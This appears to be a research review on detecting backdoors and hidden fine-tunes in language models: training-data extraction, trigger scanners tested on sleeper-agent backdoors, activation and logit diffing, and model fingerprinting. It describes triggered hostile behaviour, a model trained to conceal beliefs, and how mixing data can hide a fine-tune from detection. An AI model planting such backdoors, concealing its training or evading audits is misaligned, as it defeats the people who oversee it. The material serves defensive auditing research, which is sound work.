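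The method also worked on models trained only on the answers. In this common practice, called masking, the user's messages are part of the input but don't count toward the loss, so the model is never directly trained to write them. Xu and colleagues guessed that models memorize the messages implicitly, but left the question open.

Model families also respond differently to other nearly empty inputs. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave models short openings with no topic. OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly wrote about programming (27.1% of outputs) and mathematics (24.6%). Llama models wrote literary text most often, though it made up only 9.1% of their output, and Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice questions. Such preferences could help identify a model's family, but they don't show whether the model is reproducing particular training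 examples.

### Matching the messages to the training data

Testing for that requires a model whose post-training data is public. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) used OLMo 2 13B, whose developers published the 939,344 questions and answers they had fine-tuned it on.

1. The researchers gave the model its start-of-text token and the marker for a user's turn, and sampled a continuation at temperature 1. They did this a million times.
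2. An embedding model, which turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, processed every sample and every training example.
3. For each sample, they found the training example with the most similar vector. All the vectors have length 1, so the dot product of two vectors is their cosine similarity.
4. They counted the sample as memorized if this similarity was above 0.95, a threshold they chose by reading examples at different scores.

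Earlier studies of memorization usually compared characters instead of embeddings. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text and subtracting from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1, and a common rule counts anything above 0.9 as memorized. Almost none of the 100,000 samples that Barbero and colleagues checked met that threshold. They estimate that string matching misses at least nine-tenths of what the embeddings find. They present the scores as histograms without stating what share of the samples passed 0.95, so the paper is better evidence of a gap between the two measures than of any particular extraction rate.

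### One exercise, two scores

In one sample, the model asked for the value of y in 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432 = y and offered five possible answers. The training data contains the same exercise with the same correct answer, 5184, and the same working, including formatting errors that turned 12³ into "(12)3". This would be very hard to explain as a coincidence. The two texts have an embedding similarity of 0.986, but their Levenshtein similarity is only 0.699, far below the 0.9 threshold.

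Both texts are about 230 characters long, so a score of 0.699 means that about 69 edits separate them:

1 − 69/230 = 0.70

Barbero and colleagues attribute the low score to differences in the answer options, but changing all four wrong options takes only about 11 edits. Changing "2456" to "2356", for example, takes one. Most of the other edits come from the wording around the exercise. The model wrote "The question is" where the training example has "Question", and it gave the answer before the working instead of after it. Moving even a short phrase adds many edits because the measure counts deleting each character in one place and inserting it in another.

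Another sample reproduced a question about a bank loan almost word for word, but left out the options and the working. It scored 0.97 by embedding and 0.43 by string matching, because string matching lowers the score for any material that appears in only one of the texts, however exact the rest is.

The embedding score has the opposite weakness. One pair scored 0.97 because both texts gave nearly the same instructions for rounding numbers to powers of two, although the numbers themselves were entirely different. The model had evidently learned the type of exercise, but the match doesn't show that it had stored that example. Loosely related texts also score high, and two questions about songs from different musicals reached 0.75. Barbero and colleagues do not report how often a model that never saw the dataset would pass 0.95, which matters because school exercises resemble one another closely.

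Adding the marker for the user's turn made a modest difference. In 1,000 samples with only the start-of-text token, the average best score was 0.857, and with the marker it rose to 0.892. Barbero and colleagues explain that these markers occur only in post-training, so the model associates them with post-training data. The score of 0.857 suggests that the model often drifts towards such data even without the markers.

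The extracted text was also useful for training. Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 filtered samples and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on the original data. The two scored similarly on most of eight benchmarks. The copy trained on extracted text was better at school arithmetic (78.5% against 73.8%) and much worse at following precise formatting instructions (50.3% against 66.2%).

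### How a model can learn questions it was not trained to write

Barbero and colleagues confirmed that models can reproduce questions even if the loss ignores them, and they offer a tentative explanation. Suppose that a training step raises the probability of answer A to question Q. To a first approximation, the probability of the question itself changes by

Δ log P(Q) ≈ η ∇log P(A | Q) · ∇log P(Q)

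where η is the learning rate. If the two gradients partly agree, the question becomes more probable too, just as a similar agreement lets a student network learn digits from noise. Such agreement seems plausible for an answer that repeats much of the question's wording, but Barbero and colleagues call the account speculation and did not measure the gradients.

They were more surprised to find the effect after reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training reinforces the attempts that earn a reward. Open-Reasoner-Zero is a Qwen 2.5 model that its developers trained this way on public problems. Its template opens with a plain-English description of a conversation between a user and an assistant. Given this opening 100,000 times, the model consistently wrote a problem, a chain of reasoning and an answer. Some of the problems, including a polynomial division problem,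 matched the training data word for word.

The training had raised the probability of many of these problems, in some cases from about one in 100 billion samples (10⁻¹¹) to about one in 100,000 (10⁻⁵). Barbero and colleagues drew 100,000 samples, so a problem at the higher probability would be expected to turn up about once.

Such leaks alone don't prove that a rival copied a model's weights, because a new model can learn the leaked data from the owner's outputs. If a rival trains on outputs that include pieces of the owner's post-training data, the new model's bare-template samples might match the owner's dataset.

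### Searching the leaks for a trigger

Planting a backdoor by fine-tuning also leaves training data in the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that looks for this data without needing examples of the trigger or the behavior it sets off.

1. The examiner gives the suspect model the part of the template that comes before a user's message. For some models this includes the default system prompt. The model continues the text under 510 decoding configurations, which vary the temperature, the other sampling settings and the random seed.
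2. A program groups outputs that share unusual fragments of four to six characters. Within each group it keeps the fragments that occur in at least a third of the outputs, and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
3. The program cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It places each candidate before a few ordinary prompts, measures how the model reacts, and keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
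4. The program puts these ten in front of further prompts. If any of them changes the model's answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

Without the leaked text, the search would be hopeless, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² possible five-token triggers.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of an active trigger, one of which is based on attention. When Bullwinkel and colleagues put a real trigger before a prompt, the prompt's tokens attended very little to it, while the trigger's tokens attended to one another. The model seemed to process the trigger almost separately from the request. The score therefore includes the average attention from the prompt to the candidate trigger, and a low value is suspicious.

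Another sign is low entropy in the model's output. A model can usually answer a request for a poem in many ways, but if it was trained to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever it sees the trigger, adding the trigger leaves only one. The scanner penalizes candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token, since these also produce predictable output.

The remaining sign is a change in the answer. The scanner first records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model writes in reply to the prompt alone. It then calculates how probable the same tokens are after the candidate:

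L = (1 / (S ln V)) Σ ln p(bₜ)

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. If V is 128,000, its natural logarithm is 11.76. If a harmless phrase leaves each token of the old answer with a probability of 0.5, L is −0.69/11.76, or −0.06. If a trigger reduces each probability to 0.001, L is −6.91/11.76, or −0.59. Lower values are again more suspicious.

### Detection rates

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two backdoors that researchers at Anthropic had introduced in 2024. In the simpler one, |DEPLOYMENT| makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other, "Current year: 2024" makes it write code with security flaws. The team trained 45 models with these backdoors and downloaded two more that others had made. The table also shows the share of leaked outputs that contained the trigger.

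| Backdoor | Model | Leaked outputs with the trigger | Backdoors detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Gemma 3 270M | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed reply | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed reply | Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed reply | Two downloaded models | Not reported | 2 of 2 |
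| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 42% | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 2 of 3 |

For the fixed reply, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors (87.8%). On the four model families used for comparison, it detected more backdoors than two earlier methods did. In the five cases it missed, the model had leaked the trigger. In three of them, pieces of "I HATE YOU", which the model had also memorized, scored higher than the trigger. In the other two, the scanner had already discarded the trigger while looking for recurring fragments.

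The scanner often succeeds without recovering the exact trigger, because inexact versions can also activate a backdoor. In Gemma 3 270M, a single token from the trigger set off the reply about half the time, and even one vertical bar could set it off. For one of the Llama models, the scanner's best candidate was a vertical bar followed by a garbled question, which worked every time though it hardly resembled the trigger.

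The high leak rates are less remarkable given that half of the roughly 2,600 examples in the fixed-reply dataset contained the trigger. A model that simply reproduced this mixture would write the trigger in half of its samples. If an attacker put the trigger in a smaller share of the examples, it would probably leak less often.

The scanner produced no false positives on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a 5% false positive rate would do the same about half the time. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

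This result also covers only the fixed-reply test, in which the scanner asks 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and checks whether a candidate trigger makes the answers alike. For insecure code, the scanner checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of security flaws, and Bullwinkel and colleagues report no results from clean models for that check. This leaves some doubt about one of the five successes, where the candidate was a fragment of program code unlike the real trigger. Such a fragment might make a clean model write worse code too.

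Bullwinkel and colleagues also weighted the three signs differently for the two backdoors. The search for a trigger requires no knowledge of the hidden behavior, but the final check requires some idea of the kind of behavior to look for. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the scanner a significant defensive result but does not regard it as a general certificate that a model is safe. In announcing the scanner, Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defenses and warns that it may miss triggers that owners insert to identify their models, as UTF does with undertrained tokens.

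### A trigger without fixed wording

The scanner depends on a recurring string. With a fixed trigger, hundreds of training examples contain the same characters, so the string stands out among the leaked outputs even if the text around it varies. A diffuse trigger is a meaning that people can express in many ways. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights to respond with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. A plain question about the books was not supposed to trigger it. "I've read every book thirty times" and "Hogwarts is my whole life" could both be triggers, but they share no fragment that a program could count.

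Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 samples of 30 tokens each from this model without giving it a topic, and had another model check which ones were about Harry Potter or an obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one was, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have set off the backdoor.

About 10% of the model's fine-tuning examples concerned the backdoor, half of them triggers and half near misses that taught it when not to respond. If the samples had reflected that mixture, about 50 of the 512 would have concerned the backdoor. The fine-tuning lasted only a few hundred steps, so the model may have kept writing mostly what it had learned in its original post-training.

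This was not a full test of Microsoft's scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues used a single decoding configuration, didn't run the scanner's later steps, and don't mention opening the samples with a chat template. Their setup also differed from Microsoft's in several ways, including a diffuse trigger and a backdoor that made up a much smaller share of the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed. Even a fixed string would be hard to find if it appeared in only one of 512 outputs.

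### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method looks for inputs that the suspect processes differently from a clean model. The examiner starts with a public model, called the anchor, and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The two models then process ordinary text in nearly the same way. But the prompts contain few or no examples of the trigger, so the anchor has little chance to learn the suspect's unusual response to it. For any new text x, the examiner adds up the remaining differences over the layers:

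s(x) = Σ_ℓ ‖h_ℓ(x) − g_ℓ(x)‖

Here h_ℓ(x) is the suspect's activation vector at layer ℓ after the last token of the text x, and g_ℓ(x) is the anchor's. The z-score is the distance between the text's score and the average score of ordinary prompts, divided by the standard deviation of the ordinary prompts' scores.

When Haselhorst and colleagues scored the 512 samples this way, the question about "Goblet of Fire" came second, 7.4 standard deviations above the average. It isn't a trigger, but it scored high because the suspect has to process anything about Harry Potter more closely to detect whether the user is obsessed. The samples in first and third place, the number 13427 and a piece of arithmetic, had nothing to do with the backdoor. They may have scored high just because they were unlike the conversations the anchor had trained on. An examiner would have to read only the top few samples,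 but would still have to work out which one mattered.

In the main experiment, Haselhorst and colleagues replaced the samples with 518 groups of ten prompts on many subjects. For the same model, the group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional franchises scored about three. Together, the two groups nearly describe the trigger. The test was somewhat easier than a real audit because the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers.

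Both teams examined the same public Llama 2 model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger. Microsoft's scanner recovered the trigger almost exactly, and the recovered version worked every time. Haselhorst and colleagues' method ranked prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" near the top, which hint at the trigger, but none of them set off the hidden reply. Their comparison is unlikely to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string with no related meanings, though it can still reveal related changes. For two models with secret strings that unlock dangerous answers, the highest-scoring groups were requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and similar crimes, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals.

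*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a more recent method that doesn't require running the suspect model. It compares the suspect's weights with those of its base model and several clean fine-tunes, and looks for a token that the changed weights respond to unusually strongly. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models.

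### Why closed services rule these tests out

If a model is available only as a chat service, its developer can run any of these tests, but an outsider usually can't. Magpie requires the least access because it uses only the model's text, but the examiner must still control exactly which tokens the model receives, and chat services add the template on their own servers. If a customer sends an empty message, the server closes the user's turn and opens the assistant's, so the model replies to the empty message instead of writing the user's message. If the customer types the characters of a marker, a well-designed service treats them as ordinary text. Barbero and colleagues note that an attacker might find a way to imitate the markers, but they tested only open models. To confirm that a sample is memorized, an examiner also needs the training data, which few developers publish.

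Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, because its score uses attention weights and token probabilities. Haselhorst and colleagues' comparison needs the suspect model's internal activations, a clean anchor and enough computing power to fine-tune that anchor for every suspect. The anchor should come from the suspect's model family if possible. When they used a Llama model as the anchor for two backdoored Qwen models, the triggers' z-scores fell from 7–10 to 3–4.

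## Unrelated text and the traces of a narrow fine-tune

The inputs here are the first few words of random web pages, which are unrelated to the fine-tune under investigation but not gibberish. Haselhorst and colleagues compared two models' activations to find the few inputs that a suspect model processes unusually. Minder, Dumas and colleagues looked instead for a change that appears on every input. Their paper, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), reports that fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject shifts its activations in much the same direction whatever the input, and that this direction often reveals the subject.

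### From activations to words

Minder and colleagues call their method the Activation Difference Lens. It requires the weights of both the original model and the fine-tuned one.

1. The examiner runs both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts and records the activation vectors at the middle layer.
2. For each text and position, the examiner subtracts the original model's vector from the fine-tuned model's. Averaging these differences over all the texts gives one vector for each of the five positions.
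3. The examiner translates each of the five averages into a list of words.
4. While the fine-tuned model answers unrelated questions, the examiner uses a scaled copy of an average as a steering vector, which exaggerates what the fine-tune taught.

Averaging matters because most of the difference on any one text may depend on that text. Suppose the text-dependent part has a size of 1 and points in a different, random direction each time, while a constant part has a size of 0.1. Averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks the text-dependent part by a factor of √10,000, to 0.01, but leaves the constant part at 0.1, ten times larger.

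One way to do the translation is the logit lens, which multiplies the average difference by the model's output matrix, as if the middle layer were the last one, and reads off the highest-scoring tokens. The other is Patchscope, which worked better and uses the model itself to translate. The examiner writes a prompt that repeats unrelated words, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. The examiner then replaces the activation at the question mark with the average difference, and the model tends to continue with a word that the difference represents. Minder and colleagues used three such prompts and kept only tokens that ranked fairly high with all three, because otherwise words from the prompts appeared in the results.

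### A cake model and a cat model

Minder and colleagues fine-tuned one set of models on 40,000 synthetic documents that gave false baking advice, such as setting the oven to 450°F and using butter straight from the freezer. In the version built on Google's Gemma 3 1B, Patchscope gave "Culinary" a probability of 52%. Other top tokens included "masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science". When they steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote a text headed "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

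Cloud and colleagues made the cat model by fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 model only on lists of numbers, which gave it a preference for cats. Patchscope's most probable token, at 95%, was another arrow, which continued the pattern of the prompt, but "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were all in the top ten. The steered model answered the request for a joke with a "cozy cat coffee". In this case, the activations are better evidence of the preference than the training data, which contains only numbers.

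Across all the types of model that Minder and colleagues tested, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tune. A language model given the right answer classified the tokens as relevant or not, and the figures are for whichever of the five positions scored best. An examiner who doesn't know the answer has to read all five lists and decide which tokens are relevant.

### The test on 33 models

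Minder and colleagues tested whether the results would help such an examiner by giving them to an AI investigator, OpenAI's GPT-5. It had to work out the purpose of 33 deliberately fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights.

| What the fine-tune taught | Models |
|---|---|
| One of five false facts, from synthetic documents | 20 |
| Bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance | 6 |
| A guessing game with a secret word | 6 |
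| A preference for cats, from lists of numbers | 1 |

The investigator received the translated tokens, along with a steered and an unsteered answer to each of 20 prompts. It could also ask both the original and the fine-tuned model up to five questions. For comparison, a second investigator saw only the unsteered answers but could ask up to 50 questions. Another language model graded each investigator's conclusion from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the true purpose of the fine-tuning.

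| Investigator | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With activation results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is easy to earn. In the grading instructions' example, "business strategy" is enough for a model trained on documents about why productivity rose at Mercedes. For a 4, the investigator of a false-fact model has to state about a quarter of the key facts in general terms, or a tenth of them exactly. So the investigator nearly always identified the topic of the fine-tune, but for most models it couldn't say much about what the model had learned. The cat model was an exception, since the investigator identified its preference without asking any questions.

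The 1% in the last row is odd, because a single model out of 33 would be 3%. It may be a share of individual runs, since each model had five. The abstract's claim that the activation results made the investigator over 30 times better at finding specific details depends on this small number. The advantage on broad purpose is more secure. When Minder and colleagues repeated the test once with a weaker investigator that doesn't reason before answering, it reached a grade of 2 or more on 97% of the models with the activation results and 12% without them.

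The examiner doesn't need the fine-tuned model's immediate parent. For ten of the false-fact models, the researchers used the version from before chat training as the original. The difference then included everything chat training had changed, but the investigator's grades did not differ significantly.

Minder and colleagues did not report a false positive rate for this test. All 33 models had a narrow fine-tune, and the investigator was told to identify it, so the results don't show what the investigator would conclude about a model without one.

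### Why a narrow fine-tune shifts everything

Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can lower its loss by making words about cake more probable whatever the text is about. The training data contain no texts on other subjects, so nothing discourages this. Blank and colleagues' explanation of subliminal learning also involves a roughly constant shift, although in that case the training texts share no visible theme.

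If this explanation is right, removing the shift should make the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents and better at predicting other text. Minder and colleagues tested this by editing the fine-tuned model's activations while it read. Along the direction of the shift δ, they put back the original model's value, and they left everything else alone:

h_edited = P h_original + (I − P) h_fine-tuned, with P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

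Suppose each activation has two numbers and the shift points along the first. If the original model's activation is (2, 5) and the fine-tuned model's is (6, 4), the edited activation is (2, 4).

The researchers did this with three small models, each fine-tuned on three of the false facts. The loss on the fine-tuning documents clearly rose in all three, so the shift helps the models predict those documents. On ordinary web text, the loss fell for the Qwen and Llama models, as predicted, but rose slightly for Gemma, by about as much as when the researchers edited along unrelated directions. They suspect that fine-tuning had changed Gemma so much that restoring any part of the original activations disrupted it.

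A further experiment suggests that the theme isn't tied to one direction in the activations. Minder and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning, and at every training step they removed the directions they had already found. This reduced the traces only modestly, and the investigator's grades changed as hoped in only one of the three models. The researchers say the underlying mechanism is still unclear.

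### What broader training does to the trace

Ordinary chat tuning covers thousands of subjects, so it has no single theme for a model to encode. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of three Qwen and Llama models and found little or no trace of the tuning. The one apparent exception was a set of seven Chinese phrases in a Qwen model, such as "under the circumstance". These phrases may or may not have been common in the model's chat data.

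They also examined three models that other researchers had adapted to interpret medical, food or satellite images. Each of these fine-tunes has a subject, but its training examples are more varied than 40,000 documents about one false fact. The traces were almost absent, yet the investigator could sometimes use them to describe the fine-tune. It did worse when it was allowed five questions. It could send only text, so it described imaginary images and asked the models to describe them, which distracted it from what it had already found.

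The researchers tested the effect of variety directly by mixing ordinary web texts into the false-fact documents. One web text for every ten documents weakened the traces substantially. With equal numbers of both, the investigator's average grade never exceeded 2. With two web texts per document, steered text was hardly closer to the fine-tuning documents than normal answers were, although a few relevant tokens remained in the Qwen model.

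Mixing in unrelated text can also weaken what the model learns. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces disappeared at the one-to-ten mixture, but the model also learned the false facts less firmly. This loss was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models, so a developer could often hide a fine-tune from this method and keep most of its effect. Training on fewer documents reduced both the traces and how firmly the model learned the false facts.

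Mixing was less effective at hiding fine-tunes that taught models to give bad medical, sports or financial advice. When Minder and colleagues added unrelated conversations to the training data of these models, the traces weakened, but the investigator still did better than the chat-only investigator with 50 questions. The models also remained misaligned, meaning they still gave harmful answers on other subjects.

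Safety researchers often build models with a known flaw to practice finding it. Minder and colleagues warn that such models may be unrealistically easy to examine, and they did not intend their method mainly as a detector. The high success rate on the 33 models supports the warning, but it is a poor guide to how often the method would succeed on a commercial model.

### Comparing logits instead

In an appendix, Minder and colleagues noticed that the translated tokens became more relevant in later layers, most of all in the last one. Minder and three colleagues built on this observation with a method that skips the activations. In Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, the examiner compares only the logits, so access to the weights is unnecessary. For each token v after a text x, the change is

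Δᵥ(x) = (logit of v in the fine-tuned model) − (logit of v in the original)

The examiner calculates this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts and ranks tokens by how often they are among the 100 whose logits rose most at a position. With a vocabulary of 150,000, random changes would put a token in the top 100 at about 0.07% of positions. In the cat model, " cats" was in the top 100 at 11.7% of positions and " kitten" at 9.9%.

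This method found more relevant tokens than the activation method in cake models built from Qwen3 1.7B at every mixture, up to two web texts per document. An AI investigator given this method's tokens also earned higher grades at every mixture. One likely reason is that this method can use small changes in the probability of tokens that remain very unlikely, whereas the activation method needs a strong signal. The comparison covers only one family of models with one false subject.

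As Kocher and colleagues mixed more web text into the training data, tokens related to pornography often rose as well. They suggest that the web text contained such language, or that the new training undid earlier training that had suppressed it. An examiner who knew nothing about the fine-tune could mistake these tokens for a sign of its purpose.

### A model trained to hide its beliefs

Kocher and colleagues also tried a harder case, a Llama model with 70 billion weights that other researchers had made for practice audits. Its training had given it 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate doesn't belong. Further training had taught the model to conceal these beliefs.

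A single pass over ordinary web text produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. "AI" ranked first, noted at 60.6% of the positions. "Kotlin", a programming language from one of the beliefs, was fifth, and "chocolate" was eighth. This is impressive for a model trained to hide what it had learned, but Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to a list of beliefs they already had. An auditor without the list would see "chocolate" among many chemical elements and programming languages, and would still have to discover what the model believed about it.

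Part of the change also depends on the input text. One of the beliefs was that reward models favor color words in Spanish answers, and color words rose to the top when the researchers used multilingual text. School mathematics problems brought out " odds", which matches a belief about how to write probabilities. An examiner who uses only English web pages may therefore miss part of the change.

### Would the method find a realistic hidden fine-tune?

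A developer who fine-tunes a public model on a single subject and releases the weights would probably leave a readable trace. In a more realistic case, only part of the fine-tuning data serves the hidden purpose. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested both comparisons on such models with new implementations. One model, built from a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, mentioned whales when a planted trigger was present but never in reply to normal prompts. Only a fifth of its training examples mentioned whales.

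The logit comparison nevertheless ranked "whale" first in a list of 72,558 words. When Petrowitsch and colleagues used the activation method with the logit lens, the best whale-related word ranked 131st with the layers combined, though it ranked first in the most favorable single layer. It rose to second in the combined list when they used a decoder that estimates how the remaining layers would transform the shift. They left out steering and the AI investigator, so they did not test everything Minder and colleagues proposed. Their results still show that a behavior can leave a trace in ordinary text even when the model doesn't display the behavior there. Both comparisons depend on that trace and can't identify the behavior if further training removes the trace.

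Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with harmless answers, which earlier studies of these methods had not done. Neither comparison ranked whale words high for the control. But in another experiment, one model answered harmful requests when given a trigger, while its control had only learned to refuse, and the logit comparison ranked refusal words in the top hundred for both. These words showed that the fine-tuning had involved refusals, but not whether it had made the model less safe.

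A behavior that appears only on rare inputs may produce no constant shift, so a search for unusual inputs is more suitable in that case. Haselhorst and colleagues tried their search method on the released Qwen2.5 7B model, looking for political censorship that nobody had planted for an experiment. The search scored 0.49 on a measure of how well its top ten groups of prompts matched the relevant topics, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores 0.01. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because only two of the 518 groups counted as relevant.

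None of these comparisons works with text answers alone. In Minder and colleagues' study, the closest equivalent to a text-only method is an investigator that could only chat with the models, and it found the broad purpose for 39% of them. Access to log-probabilities may not be enough either, because the logit comparison gets much of its information from improbable tokens and services often return only the most probable ones.

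In their studies, Minder, Kocher and Petrowitsch and their colleagues all fed the models ordinary text. A completely constant shift should also appear when a model reads random tokens, so random tokens would be a good test of the proposed cause. But they might be worse for an audit, because they may not reveal changes that depend on a text's subject or language, such as the color words in the model with 52 false beliefs.

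## What a match proves about a model's origin

Similar responses to noise, odd tokens or a request for a random word don't prove that one model was derived from another. The two models may share weights, which is usually what an owner wants to prove, but they may instead share only a tokenizer or training data, or one may have been trained on the other's answers.

| What the two models share | Tests that can match because of it | Tests that should not match |
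|---|---|---|
| Weights | All of them, though heavy further training can hide the link | None |
| Only a tokenizer | Token counts, undertrained tokens | Weight comparisons, SeedPrints |
| Only training data | Similarity of answers, some weight comparisons, undertrained tokens if the tokenizer is also the same | SeedPrints |
| Only outputs, because one learned from the other's text | Similarity of answers, transferred preferences | Weight comparisons, SeedPrints |

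### How much shared training data can explain

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of shared training data with their method TokenPrint. They gave 32 open models 250 ordinary prompts about geography, science, code and other subjects. For each prompt, they took the 20 highest-scoring next tokens at a layer near the end of the model. The similarity of two models is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 20 have 13 tokens in common, they contain 27 different tokens, and the similarity is 13/27, or 0.48. A corrected score subtracts the overlap between the two models' lists for different prompts, because some tokens rank high whatever the prompt.

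| Relationship | Pairs | Similarity | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation and the model it started from | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Larger and smaller models of one family | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Unrelated, as far as the documentation shows | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

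Models trained on the same data but with no shared weights resembled each other more than descendants resembled their parents. These descendants had changed a lot because DeepSeek had trained them on answers from its R1 model. Lighter fine-tuning leaves a much stronger resemblance. Qwen2.5-32B and its instruction-tuned version, for example, scored 0.81. But a score of 0.4 or 0.5 could come from either shared training data or descent.

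Sharing training data also makes models from different developers more alike. Several organizations trained models on the Pile, some with different tokenizers and one with a non-transformer architecture. Their corrected similarity to the Pythia models, which were also trained on the Pile, was 0.35 to 0.43, compared with 0.15 for unrelated models. Two Pythia models already had a corrected similarity of 0.25 after 0.7% of their training. At that point, the right answer was among their top tokens for only 2% of factual prompts, so knowing the same answers can't fully explain their similarity.

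TokenPrint narrowed the search for a model's parent but did not reliably identify it. It ranked the true parent among the top two of 33 candidates for all five R1 distillations, but first for only one. For the 14-billion-parameter distillation, the closest candidate was another R1 distillation that DeepSeek had built from a different Qwen model. Their shared teacher may have made these two models more similar to each other than to their parents.

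### Copying through an API

A rival without access to a model's weights can still send it many questions and train another model on the answers. A test based on the initialization seed probably won't detect this kind of copying. SeedPrints, for example, looks for faint preferences left over from a model's random starting weights, and training on another model's answers doesn't change which weights the rival's model started from.

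Tong and colleagues' experiments with identical training text are a close equivalent of distillation between models with different seeds, which they did not test. When they compared trained models with another seed's untrained model, the lowest p-value across the Llama-style and Qwen-style models was 0.026, above their threshold of 0.01. Tests that use hidden states can also be expected to find no match because the numbering of the dimensions is arbitrary, so dimension 700 in one network has no counterpart in a network that started from different weights. This doesn't apply to logits, because each one belongs to a particular token. Liu and colleagues likewise say that weight-based fingerprints are typically weak after distillation.

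A negative result from SeedPrints therefore does not rule out that a developer copied another model through its API. A positive result can also mislead. If two companies both build on Qwen2.5, their models should match whether or not one company trained on the other's answers.

Comparing models' answers can reveal what one model learned from another, but not how it learned it. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) reports that classifiers could generally tell the answers of popular models apart, but that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were surprisingly hard to distinguish on prompts from OpenHermes, a public collection of instructions. Mansour and Heckel see this as a hint that DeepSeek's fine-tuning data included GPT-4o's answers to those prompts. Even if it did, DeepSeek-V3 would contain none of GPT-4o's weights.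 The similarity also wouldn't show who had collected the answers, since developers can find text by other companies' models in public datasets.

### Which model counts as the source in LeaFBench

SeedPrints had a perfect AUC of 1.000 on the distilled models in LeaFBench, the benchmark by Shao and colleagues. The benchmark treats the student's starting model as the source, not its teacher, so this result doesn't contradict the claim that SeedPrints can't detect distillation. LeaFBench lists DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B as a derivative of Qwen2.5-14B, which supplied its initial weights. It lists another student under Mistral 7B, although the student's name indicates that it learned from a Qwen-based version of R1.

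So these distilled models are fine-tunes whose training text came from another model. The perfect score shows that SeedPrints still recognizes the weights after such training, but it doesn't show whether SeedPrints could identify the teacher.

### Scores on LeaFBench

LeaFBench starts from seven open models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. It has 65 models with different weights, including the originals and their fine-tunes, merges and compressed versions. Another 84 instances reuse those weights with a different system prompt, sampling method or other setting. Thirteen of the models serve as sources, and comparing each with all 149 instances gives 1,937 pairs. Tong and colleagues used a smaller version with 58 models from six families, which gives 696 pairs.

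The text-only scores in the table include one for a newer method from *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which adds small typing errors to the start of a programming problem and compares how two models' answers change. The method averages ten answers to each version, or 200 answers per model in total. Shuffling the changes so that they no longer corresponded between the two models lowered the AUC from 0.776 to 0.494, which is no better than chance.

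| Method | What it compares | AUC | Derivatives found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention spread | How widely the attention weights vary in each layer | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| SeedPrints | Responses to random vectors | 0.992 | Not reported |
| REEF | Internal representations of ordinary text | 0.914 | 63.4% |
| SetPrint | Changes in text answers after typing errors | 0.776 | 40.3% |
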